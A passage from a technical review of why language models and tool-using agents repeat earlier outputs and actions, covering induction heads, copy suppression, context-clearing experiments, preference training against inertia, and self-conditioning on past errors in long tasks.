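| Both | over 90 in three of the five tasks |
| The same number of random neurons and heads | almost none |

Doan and colleagues infer that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which push the model to repeat. But the fall in recall may overstate the loss of ability. With either group switched off, the model usually labeled more of the unpatterned sequences correctly, so part of the fall may come from a shift towards answering "Bar". Removing several heads also led to broken output on some tasks.

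Either way, the model looped less but could no longer do the task from its examples. Switching off the late neurons also lowered its translation scores by about 4 to 12 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. Switching off neurons in the middle layers worked better. The model looped less, still learned from examples almost as well, and lost less than one BLEU point. An agent also relies on learning from examples when it reuses the format of a call that worked, so simply suppressing copying could do more harm than good.

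### Copy suppression

Models also contain components that reduce copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In its example, the phrase "All's fair in love and" should be followed by "war", but earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely.

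To measure how much of the head's behavior is copy suppression, the researchers removed everything else it did and ran the model on ordinary web text. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output. The researchers could not say exactly when the suppression becomes strong or weak, or why models develop it.

Copy suppression means that a token's presence in the input can lower the probability that the model repeats it, as well as raise it. Whether the model repeats the token depends on the balance between the components that promote copying and those that suppress it. The self-reinforcement that Xu, Liu and colleagues measured occurs when the copying components have the stronger effect.

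Copy suppression can also make a copying head look less important in an ablation experiment than it is. When researchers remove the copying head, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so its own effect shrinks, which partly compensates for the removal. In one task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of such compensation to suppressing heads.

### Different routes into the same loop

Identical loops can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written texts. Under greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. For each loop, the researchers then had two prompts that led to the same output: the natural text that triggered it and an artificial prompt that contained the repeated passage twice.

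With the artificial prompts, a few heads did most of the copying, while some others suppressed it. The model gave the repeated tokens a low probability after one copy and a much higher one after two. With the natural prompts, the probability was high from the start, many heads each contributed a little, and none strongly suppressed the repetition. Two heads were active in both cases, but in the natural loops they peaked about two cycles later, once the text contained enough copies to imitate. What starts a loop may therefore differ from what keeps it going.

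When the input already contained several repeats, the model usually kept looping even with sampling. It tended to keep repeating the same passage after an artificial prompt, but often looped on something else after a natural one.

Mahaut and Franzon chose the natural prompts because they led to loops, but applied no such selection to the single copy they used as the artificial baseline. That could explain some of the difference in early probabilities. The distinction was also less clear in the smallest model they tested.

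Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* and conclude that runaway repetition comes from attention heads, neurons and other internal features acting together, rather than from one faulty part.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may start looping for another reason. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and companies trained them on better examples of following instructions, but it returned in reasoning models. Their training text includes a lot of backtracking and reflection, which are themselves cyclic. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that these models tend to start looping when their reasoning reaches an impasse. Loops of repeated statements often follow reflective phrases, and the model's attention concentrates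 on certain tokens just before the repetition begins. If the model gets stuck before it starts repeating itself, copying explains only why it stays stuck.

### Training data or the trained network

Researchers also disagree about why models are prone to repetition. Some attribute it to repetition in the training text, and others to the trained network itself.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, make the case for the data. They measured repetition as the share of word pairs in a text that had already appeared in it:

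$$\text{rep-2} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different word pairs}}{\text{total number of word pairs}}$$

In one study, researchers split each of five datasets into six parts, from least to most repetitive, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

In a second experiment, the researchers randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training. On Wikipedia text, this cut rep-2 in the output from 47% to 10%, compared with 3.6% for human writing. Hiding the same number of random tokens cut it only to 38%, so the benefit came mostly from hiding repeats. Hiding repeats also made the model worse at predicting real text. Li and colleagues think self-reinforcement is a by-product of normal learning. In real articles, a word related to the topic is more likely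 to appear if it has appeared before, and a model learns to rely on that.

Llama 2, a larger model, showed the same pattern. Its rep-2 score was 48% before any further training, 15% after training on instructions and answers with little repetition, and 54% after training on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia.

These interventions show that training data matters. They don't rule out the network explanation, because hiding repeated phrases also removes the material from which a model could learn to copy. The data may explain why a copying circuit forms, while the circuit may explain how the model repeats text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) cites earlier work that combines the two explanations in this way, including a finding that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text determines whether induction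 heads form.

Vera Zúñiga asked whether models trained on the same text end up with the same tendency. He started each of 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step he took the most probable next token and fed back only the latest two tokens. He counted how often a model got stuck repeating one token forever.

Several of the models were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, but got stuck at different rates. Pythia-160M got stuck from 43% of its starting points, while the similarly sized GPT-Neo-125M got stuck from 5%. Larger and smaller models in each family followed the same pattern. Both families often reached a line break, but Pythia then wrote line breaks forever, while GPT-Neo moved on. GPT-Neo-1.3B ended up returning mostly to the line break from 54% of its starting points, but it never got stuck there.

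So the training text and the size of a model don't together determine whether it gets stuck. The other causes are unknown, because the families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and much else. Vera Zúñiga says that a comparison of finished models can't refute Li and colleagues' experiments. Pythia was also the only family trained on the Pile that got stuck. His measure lets a model see only the last two tokens, and when he raised this to 16, four of the six models he tested no longer got stuck at all. An agent reads thousands of tokens at every step, so this part of the dispute has little direct bearing on agents.

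### From copied tokens to chosen actions

An agent writes a tool call token by token, so induction heads can influence it. Suppose the agent has reached customer 38 and has written an update up to the name of the new plan. The next word at that point in the 37 earlier calls was "standard", so the induction heads would make "standard" more likely again. But the agent had already made its mistake at the beginning of the call, when it started the update instead of leaving the record alone and moving on to customer 39. None of the experiments on repeated text measured that kind of choice.

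Literal copying can't fully explain the error either. An agent that copied its last update exactly would update customer 37 again. To wrongly update customer 38, it has to copy the kind of action and fill in the new number. Induction heads might support this, since one of them matched months and animals, but continuing a labeled list is much simpler than deciding what to do with a customer's record.

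An experimenter could test whether this circuit contributes to the errors by moving the hold flag within each record, without changing the facts or the length of the input. If the flag comes last, the agent reads "contract hold: yes" just before it acts, and none of the first 37 records ended that way. If the flag comes earlier and every record ends with the same few fields, the most recent tokens match 37 cases in which an update came next. Matching on recent tokens should therefore cause more errors when the flag comes early. A difference would not be conclusive, since a model might simply make better use of whatever it read last.

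Agents also differ from the models in these experiments, most of which were small and many of which wrote plain text under greedy decoding. An agent typically runs on a larger model trained to follow instructions, and it receives new information after every call. It can also use the record of an earlier call as evidence that the work is done, which is probably why Chen and colleagues' agent repeated completed calls far less often when it could see the record.

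Wan and colleagues offer evidence closer to the case of agents. They report "diagonal" attention, in which an agent's new reply attends to the matching parts of its earlier ones. Failed calls complicate the comparison, because copying the call and reading the error message are separate processes. The work on text makes it plausible that a long run of updates makes an agent more likely to produce another, since the components that would cause this exist. To prove it, researchers would have to weaken those components at customer 38 and see whether the agent then respects the hold. Doan and colleagues' results suggest this would be difficult, because an agent without its induction heads might be unable to write a valid call at all.

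## Agents that imitate their own earlier turns

In JetBrains' *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction*, the engineer Denis Domanskii describes testing a coding agent built with Koog, the software company's open-source agent framework, on a bug in how a math library parsed fractions. After about 100 messages, the transcript was approaching the model's limit, so the harness asked the model for a summary of the key facts to replace it. The model answered with another tool call. The harness saved the text of that call as the summary, and the agent, with no useful record of its work, started the task again.

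Domanskii first suspected the tool list. He sent the request with no tools, and the model still produced a call to read a directory. Moving the request into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the input, didn't help either. The model wrote a summary once, but put it inside a call to create a file named "summary.txt". He finally solved the problem by joining the whole transcript into one block of text, with tags around each call and result, and sending it as a single user message with an instruction to summarize it.

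Domanskii's explanation is that 100 calls in a row had acted as examples of how to reply. The fix partly supports this. With it, the model could summarize much the same text as before, so neither length nor lack of ability is a good explanation for the failure. But the model may have learned in training to continue any transcript of tool calls with another call, in which case five calls might have had the same effect as 100. Domanskii reports no trial with a short transcript and no failure rates.

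Ji says the repeated actions in Manus's résumé reviews led to drift, overgeneralization and sometimes hallucination. Manus responded by introducing small variations in the template, wording, order and formatting of actions and observations. Ji doesn't say how much this helped. He also advises leaving failed calls in the transcript rather than cleaning them out.

Google describes a similar tendency in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, and once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model accepts more than a million tokens, so this tendency appeared before the context window was full. Google calls the observation "anecdotal".

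Reports like these show that the behavior occurs in working agents, but not what causes it. In the Pokémon game, the number of earlier actions and the length of the input grew together, so either could have contributed to the repetition. The agent may also have repeated moves because it was stuck and had no better option. Engineers write up the failures they notice rather than the correct tool calls, much as Norman's informants reported their slips. These reports therefore don't show how often the behavior occurs.

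### Diagonal attention

Wan and colleagues tried to measure conversational inertia, starting with attention. When an agent writes the 10th token of a new reply, it gives extra weight to tokens near the 10th position in its earlier replies. This appears as a diagonal line when attention is plotted with the new reply on one axis and an earlier reply on the other.

To put a number on the diagonal, they ran the model once over a transcript, took the attention weights from the last layer and averaged them over all the heads. For each token of the new reply, they added up the weights on tokens within five places of the same position in earlier replies, and then averaged the sums:

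$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k}\;\sum_{|j-i|\le 5} w_{i,(k,j)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the new reply, and $w_{i,(k,j)}$ is the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ of earlier reply $k$.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, $D$ averaged 0.0205, or about 2% of all attention, while total attention to earlier replies was 9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.5% and 7%. Llama also repeated its previous action less often than Qwen (17% of the time versus 22% in a maze, and 6% versus 28% in a crafting game). These results fit the theory, but two models are too few to establish a relationship.

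The 2% is hard to interpret on its own. A band of 11 tokens covers more than a fifth of a 50-token reply, so if replies were about that long, attention spread evenly over them would give almost the same figure. The plots show a clear diagonal, but this could be harmless. An agent's replies share a format, usually a thought followed by an action, and attention to the matching position may help the model reproduce it. In the maze example that Wan and colleagues plot, the diagonal is strong even though the replies vary.

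They also found that the share of attention on earlier replies kept rising as the transcript grew, while the share on user messages, which contain the observations, stayed about level. They take this as evidence that the problem is imitation, not just length. The evidence is suggestive because the number of observations was growing too.

### Clearing the history

Wan and colleagues then tested what happens when an agent sees less of its own past. They used eight text-based tasks:

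- finding a way through a maze
- household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld)
- online shopping (WebShop)
- crafting items as in Minecraft
- crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole
- Hangman
- the number puzzle 2048
- the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour

Each task allowed between 40 and 120 steps. The agent worked with one of four kinds of history, in which a round means one observation and the agent's reply to it. The full history kept everything, up to a cap in some tasks. A sliding window kept the latest six rounds. With periodic clearing, the history grew until it reached 12 rounds, and the harness then deleted all but the latest one. The fourth version added a summary at each clearing. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores out of 100, before and after a form of training that Wan and colleagues designed to reduce inertia:

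| History | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 | 59.0 |
| Sliding window | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Periodic clearing with summaries | 68.8 | 70.8 |

The full history did worst, although it contained the most information. The window and periodic clearing both gave the agent six rounds on average, so average length can't explain the four-point gap between them. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to the window always containing the agent's last six replies. If the agent is repeating itself, each new move replaces an old one of the same kind and the pattern stays in the input, whereas clearing leaves only one reply to copy.

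Summaries added nothing before training, which suggests that most of their benefit in such systems comes from deleting the old replies. However, the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, and a model better at summarizing might have made them more useful.

The other two models also did best on average with periodic clearing. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.6 with the full history, 66.0 with a window and 71.1 with clearing, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.3, 58.6 and 59.2. The effect of clearing varied widely between tasks. Qwen's score in the maze rose from 39 with the full history to 83 with clearing, but GPT-4o-mini did best at chores and shopping with the full history.

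The most direct evidence of imitation comes from a separate maze experiment. Wan and colleagues placed the agent at the same point in the same maze and started its history with one of two invented four-move openings. One was "left, left, up, up", an efficient route to that point, and the other was "right, left, right, left", which wasted all four moves. Agents given the wasteful opening did far worse with both the full history and the window. Length can't explain the difference, because the openings were equally long.

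Agents given the bad opening reached the goal in 2 of 64 runs (3.1%) with the window and 21 of 64 (32.8%) with periodic clearing. With the window, the four planted moves dropped out of the input within a few steps, so the agent's own moves had presumably continued the pattern by then. Imitation may not explain the whole effect, since an agent that has gone left and up has also seen more of the maze than one that has stepped back and forth.

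Besides changing the number of replies to copy, clearing removes misleading observations and makes the instructions a larger share of the input. Just before a cut, the agent also has more history than it would with a window, 11 rounds instead of six.

This extra memory mattered in a follow-up that ran each of 50 household tasks 16 times under each method. Clearing beat the window by at least 30 percentage points on nine tasks and lost by that much on one. In one of the tasks that favored clearing, the agent had to remember which places it had already checked, so clearing's advantage there came from longer memory, not weaker imitation. Longer memory hurt in a task that favored the window. The simulator answered "nothing happens" after an action that had succeeded, and the agent with the longer history tended to keep treating that action as a failure.

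How much history an agent should keep also depends on the task. In the eight tasks, cutting back to one round worked better than cutting back to six (68.9 against 62.1). On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, an agent that kept six rounds answered 29.3% correctly, compared with 25.0% for one that kept none. That difference is not large, given standard errors between 1.5 and 1.8 points.

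In the plan-change job, periodic clearing would leave the agent with at most 11 earlier calls to copy when it reached customer 38, instead of 74. But unless the harness kept a separate list of finished customers, the agent could lose track of them, and the DeLoop experiment suggests that it would then repeat some.

### Training on long and short histories

The training method behind the last column of the table is Context Preference Learning. It assumes that in the same situation, an action chosen with a long history reflects more inertia than one chosen with a short history. At a given step, the model chooses one action after reading the long history and another after reading only the latest six rounds. The researchers discard the pair if the two actions are the same. Otherwise, they label the short-history action as preferred and the long-history action as rejected.

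The agent then carries out the long-history action and moves on to the next step. This is deliberate, because it means that the collected histories contain the sort of rut that the model should learn to leave. Wan and colleagues gathered 1,000 pairs from each of the eight tasks and trained on them with direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers. It minimizes

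$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^{\text{short}} \mid C^{\text{short}})}{\pi_0(a^{\text{short}} \mid C^{\text{short}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^{\text{long}} \mid C^{\text{short}})}{\pi_0(a^{\text{long}} \mid C^{\text{short}})}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $C^{\text{short}}$ is the short history, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the short-history action more likely than the original model did, and the long-history action less likely. Both probabilities are conditional on the short history, so the model never sees a long one during this training. Its score with the full history still rose from 54.4 to 59.0.

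The procedure doesn't check whether the preferred action was any better, so it needs no rewards or expert examples. But it works only if short histories lead to better actions on average. It would work poorly on a task where the right action depends on a fact that appeared 50 steps earlier.

The gains were also much smaller for Llama. Its score with periodic clearing rose from 59.2 to 59.8, and its score with the full history fell slightly. Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama had less inertia to remove. Alternatively, part of Qwen's gain may have come from practice, because the training pairs came from the same eight tasks as the test. Qwen still reached 71.0 when only 0.02% of its parameters were trained, which makes memorization less likely but doesn't rule out greater familiarity with the tasks.

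Diagonal attention fell by more than 10% after training, a larger drop than in attention to earlier replies overall. Wan and colleagues infer from this that the model had not simply learned to ignore its history. They don't claim to have proved that diagonal attention causes the poor scores. Training changed both the agent's choices and its attention, so diagonal attention might have fallen because the agent repeated itself less.

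### Frequent actions and rewarding ones

An agent can also repeat an action because that action has been rewarded. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a simple game to separate this from copying. The model reads a list of earlier choices and their rewards, then chooses one of ten buttons, each with a different average reward. The researchers generated the earlier choices at random and then repeated the last one up to 100 times.

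Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model tested, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, and more repetitions made it less certain of its choice. Its weakness was settling on the best button it had tried so far. When it played the game itself, it tried only about 65% of the buttons in 50 turns. The log of either model would contain a long run of identical choices, but only the small model was repeating a choice because it was frequent.

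Because the two model sizes behaved differently, Wan and colleagues' results, most of which come from 8-billion-parameter models, may not hold for models of other sizes. The button test is also far simpler than agent work. The larger model could see from the list which button had given the highest rewards, but an agent looking at 37 successful updates has no score for the option of leaving customer 38 alone.

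### Judging its own search

Whether an agent continues on its course may depend on who appears to have taken the previous step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, tested this with web searches. They collected 245 searches that had returned nothing relevant, so that the right move was to search again, and 209 that had returned at least one page worth opening. Three people had to agree on each label. Each model saw the same results in two forms. In one, the transcript showed the model itself making the search. In the other, the results appeared as reference information, with no earlier action by the model. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

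| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, outside information | Useful results, own search | Useful results, outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66 | 87 | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 | 82 | 95 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 62 | 98 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 59 | 98 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 25 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen3-max | 26 | 41 | 98 | 97 |

Every model was worse at rejecting bad results, but better at opening useful pages, when the search appeared to be its own. Presenting the search as someone else's therefore made the models more willing to search again, whether the results were good or bad. For all six models, this helped more with bad results than it hurt with good ones.

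Zhang and colleagues call this inertia bias and attribute it to ownership of the earlier action, but the evidence for ownership is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Qwen3-max wrote all the search queries, so the other five models had not made the searches that the transcript attributed to them. The two versions also differ in format. A search call followed by its results may simply resemble the first half of "search, then open a page", a sequence that is common in training data. A third version, with the same call and results attributed to a different agent, would help separate the two explanations.

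The transcript also contained only one earlier search, so it had no pattern of repeated actions to imitate. This is instead a tendency to follow through on the last step, which may be separate from imitating a long run of actions. Customer 38 could involve both, because the agent has just read the record and has followed that step with an update in all 37 earlier cases.

### Carryover in conversations

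Studies of ordinary chat without tools have found similar effects. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, use the term "contextual inertia" for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning after the user has changed the facts. They studied problems that a user either reveals piece by piece, or first states with wrong details and then corrects. Llama-3.1-8B solved 78% of math problems when it received all the information at once, but 44% when it arrived in pieces.

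The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. Most followed it closely, and the ratings were similar for right and wrong answers. The models seem to build on their previous reply regardless of its quality. GPT-4o also traced roughly 70–90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies rather than to a new error in the last turn. That figure depends on GPT-4o's judgment and may be too high, because a judge looking for the origin of a mistake in 10 earlier messages will often find a candidate.

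Their remedy is more selective than Context Preference Learning. During training, the model receives a reward for a correct final answer, and a further reward if the original model would have assigned that answer a high probability when given all the information in one message. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 44% to 65% on math problems presented in pieces, but fell from 78% to 75% on problems presented whole. After this training, models still followed their earlier replies closely in conversations that had been going well, but less so in those going badly.

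A simpler test is to take the earlier replies out. Huang and colleagues found that cutting each one to a single sentence, or keeping only the latest exchange, often left the quality of the next answer unchanged while using about an eighth of the text. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites their work in support of a stronger claim, that a model's earlier replies make a correct answer less likely on average:

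$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t)$$

Here $U_t$ is the user's messages so far and $A_{t-1}$ is the model's earlier replies. The argument is that each reply contains the model's interpretation of the task at that point, and later replies inherit it even after the user has clarified the task. This happened with the UMAP code. But if quality stays the same without the earlier replies, that shows only that those replies weren't needed, and more than a third of the user messages in Huang and colleagues' conversations were self-contained. An agent's steps usually depend on each other far more than the turns in these conversations did.

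Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked whether a behavior in one turn makes the same behavior more likely in the next. They looked at wrong factual answers, refusals and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user to please them. For each behavior they added two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) = P(\text{present} \mid \text{present before}) + P(\text{absent} \mid \text{absent before})$$

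If the previous turn makes no difference, the sum is 1. Across three open models and six datasets, the average was 1.31. Refusals had the highest values, close to 1.6, and wrong answers the lowest, at 1.12 and 1.13. On one set of factual questions, the chance of a wrong answer was 74% after a wrong answer and 62% after a right one. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 only on facts and sycophancy, and their values ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

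As with diagonal attention, the researchers found an internal correlate of the behavior in the open models. Carryover was stronger where the internal states with and without the behavior were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, carryover mostly disappeared even though the internal states stayed about as far apart, so the separation can't produce carryover by itself.

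The shuffling result also points to a problem with the main measurement. Simhi and colleagues had put similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. A model that knows little about medieval kings, for example, will get several questions on them wrong in a row, even if no answer affects the next. Shuffling breaks up these clusters, so measured carryover would fall for that reason too.

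To separate carryover from the effect of how the questions were grouped, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions after different preceding turns, some with the behavior and some without it. The two probabilities then add up to about 1.03 for both sets of factual questions, and to between 1.05 and 1.20 for refusals and sycophancy. These sums are all above 1, so some carryover remains in every case, but there is very little for factual errors, where most of the original effect may have come from the grouping.

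## How past errors affect later steps: the running-sum experiment

Simhi and colleagues' measurements depended partly on how they grouped their questions. To find out whether errors lead to more errors, researchers need steps that are all equally hard, so Sinha and colleagues used simple addition.

### A dictionary and a running total

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The total starts at 0. At every turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. The model gets the plan from the user and the knowledge from the dictionary, so it can only go wrong in execution.

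Sinha and colleagues score the replies in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model made the latest update correctly, even if it started from a wrong total. By this measure, a model that replies 88, 58, −6 has made one mistake, at "coach". If each total were instead compared with the correct one, a single slip would make nearly every later total count as wrong, and the error rate would rise automatically.

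The experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, and turn accuracy kept falling as the runs went on.

Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two given numbers. When they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to do the lookup. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

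### The horizon formula

Even a small, constant error rate ruins a long task eventually. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its steps don't influence each other, and it never repairs a mistake. It then completes $H$ steps without an error with probability $p^H$. To find the length at which this probability has dropped to some level $s$, set the two equal and take logarithms:

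$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, a model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has 693. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can manage. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, which is why Sinha and colleagues think such tests give an illusion of slowing progress.

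The formula also gives step accuracy from horizon length. A horizon of 15 steps corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95.5%, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen after its near-perfect start.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, and self-conditioning means that the rate is not constant. Imagine two agents that each work through 100 steps. One makes an error at 1% of steps throughout, so its expected number of errors is 1. The other also starts at 1%, but its rate jumps to 5% after its first error. It makes a first error somewhere in the run with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63. The average number of steps remaining after that error is 36.6, counting error-free runs as zero. Its expected number of errors is therefore

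$$0.63 + 0.05 \times 36.6 \approx 2.5$$

Both agents complete all 100 steps without an error in 37% of runs, and both have a 50% horizon of 69 steps. The horizon depends only on when the first error occurs, so finding out whether that error made others more likely would require looking at the steps after it.

### Planting errors in the history

The fall in turn accuracy fits the second agent, but a longer input could cause the same fall. To separate the effect of past errors from that of input length, Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals in a chosen share of the model's earlier replies and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

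With a fully correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the history explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, which suggests that the errors themselves also reduce accuracy. However, planted errors may differ from those a model would make, and a history full of inexplicable totals could lead the model to infer that the task isn't ordinary addition.

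Larger models stayed more accurate over long runs. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they too became less accurate as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from in-context learning. A larger model is better at matching the kind of text it is continuing, which here is a record of someone getting sums wrong. In Schmied and colleagues' button game, by contrast, the larger model was much less likely to copy a frequent choice. Greater size may make a model less likely to repeat an action just because it was frequent, but may not reduce the effect of past errors.

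### Why thinking helped

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to recheck their totals, or taking a majority vote over several answers, worked much less reliably.

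Gemma3 models wrote out some working when instructed to think step by step, but this did not stop them from self-conditioning either. This test is less clean because the researchers had to use a program to write flawed working for the earlier turns. When earlier turns contained no working, the models stopped producing any, despite the instruction, which is itself a small case of a model imitating its own earlier replies.

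The Qwen3 models differ from this setup in two ways, and either could explain the result. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, may have weakened the tendency to continue text in the most likely way. Or the improvement may come from the harness, which deletes old reasoning after each turn, so the model works on every turn from scratch.

Some evidence supports the training explanation. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models on examples of recognizing and correcting them. This hardly helped, and models that detected one of their own errors often repeated it. Wu and colleagues think reinforcement learning works better because the model learns from its own mistakes.

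The evidence on deleted reasoning is less clear. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code derived from a text. The agent had to carry four large numbers through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the last. Of the 34 runs on the main service that ended in an answer, 21 were correct. By the horizon formula, that implies a step accuracy of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs ended without an answer, although some of those were abandoned development runs. When Pai and Xian deleted the model's old reasoning from its input, its success rate collapsed. Moving the same words into its visible replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

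So deleting old reasoning can't be a general fix. Perhaps each model does best with the kind of history it saw in training. The two experiments also differ in that Pai and Xian planted no errors in the history, and correct notes are worth keeping. A more direct test would be to give the Qwen3 thinking models their old, flawed reasoning back and see whether self-conditioning returned.

Sinha and colleagues also noticed that the thinking models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. The running total appears only in those answers, so a model that ignored them would have to add up all the words again from the beginning. If that is what happened, thinking helped by letting the models work without their earlier answers, more than by making them resistant to errors in those answers. An agent can do the same with customer 38 by going back to the request and the customer's record,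 unless its own earlier note is the only source for a fact it needs.

### Shorter histories and real agent tasks

Removing old turns helped a model that didn't think. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, and the smaller this sliding window was, the longer the model kept its total correct. The task suits a window unusually well, because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. A window also shortens the input, so this result can't show how much of the gain came from removing errors. (In Wan and colleagues' tasks, periodic clearing worked better than a window.)

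Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (shopping tasks) and GAIA (questions for general-purpose assistants). They read other researchers' existing annotations of failed runs for signs that an agent had kept repeating earlier mistakes, rather than running an experiment. They estimate that about 48% of the ALFWorld failures, 33% of the WebShop failures and 20% of the GAIA failures resemble self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

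These percentages are best read as an upper limit. An agent that doesn't know how to search a shop will fail in the same way many times, whether or not its earlier failures affect later ones. The sample also leaves out runs in which an agent made an early mistake and recovered.

### Which part of the task fails

A running sum produces one number per turn, so it can't show which part of the task went wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored three parts of the task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records, each containing a short code, two numbers to add and a random string to copy. The model also had to number its replies and flag any code that had already appeared. Its replies, including the mistakes, stayed in the history.

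Over 20 runs, the three parts behaved quite differently:

| Part of the task | Errors per step, first 200 records | Errors per step, last 200 records |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a duplicate code | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| Copying the code and adding the numbers | about 0.4–0.5% | about 0.4–0.5% |
| Counting the records | 0 | 0 |

The counts for duplicates and for copying and adding stop at a run's first error of that kind. A second set of 20 runs on another machine gave similar results.

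The rise in duplicate errors probably has causes other than self-conditioning. Codes that repeated after 150 or 300 records could only come up late, and the model often missed those. When a code repeated after 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. False alarms did increase, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740, perhaps because the model had more old codes to confuse them with. Serval also looked only at steps where the model had made no earlier error of any kind. The rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Self-conditioning can't explain that rise, because there were no earlier errors to condition on, though eight errors are too few to settle much.

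At about record 100, Serval then changed the count in the model's latest reply to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Under the running-sum scoring rule, none of the later counts would be new errors, because the model added 1 correctly each time. One wrong value can therefore make the rest of a job wrong without raising the error rate. Someone reading a log that only marks each result as right or wrong could not distinguish this from self-conditioning.

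The count was also easy to disrupt. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, while its copying and adding got no worse that he could detect. In a shorter follow-up, he tested a reminder that gave the correct last number:

| Added before each record | Runs with a counting error, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 |
| Irrelevant text and an exact reminder | 0 |
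| Irrelevant text and neutral filler as long as the reminder | 19 |

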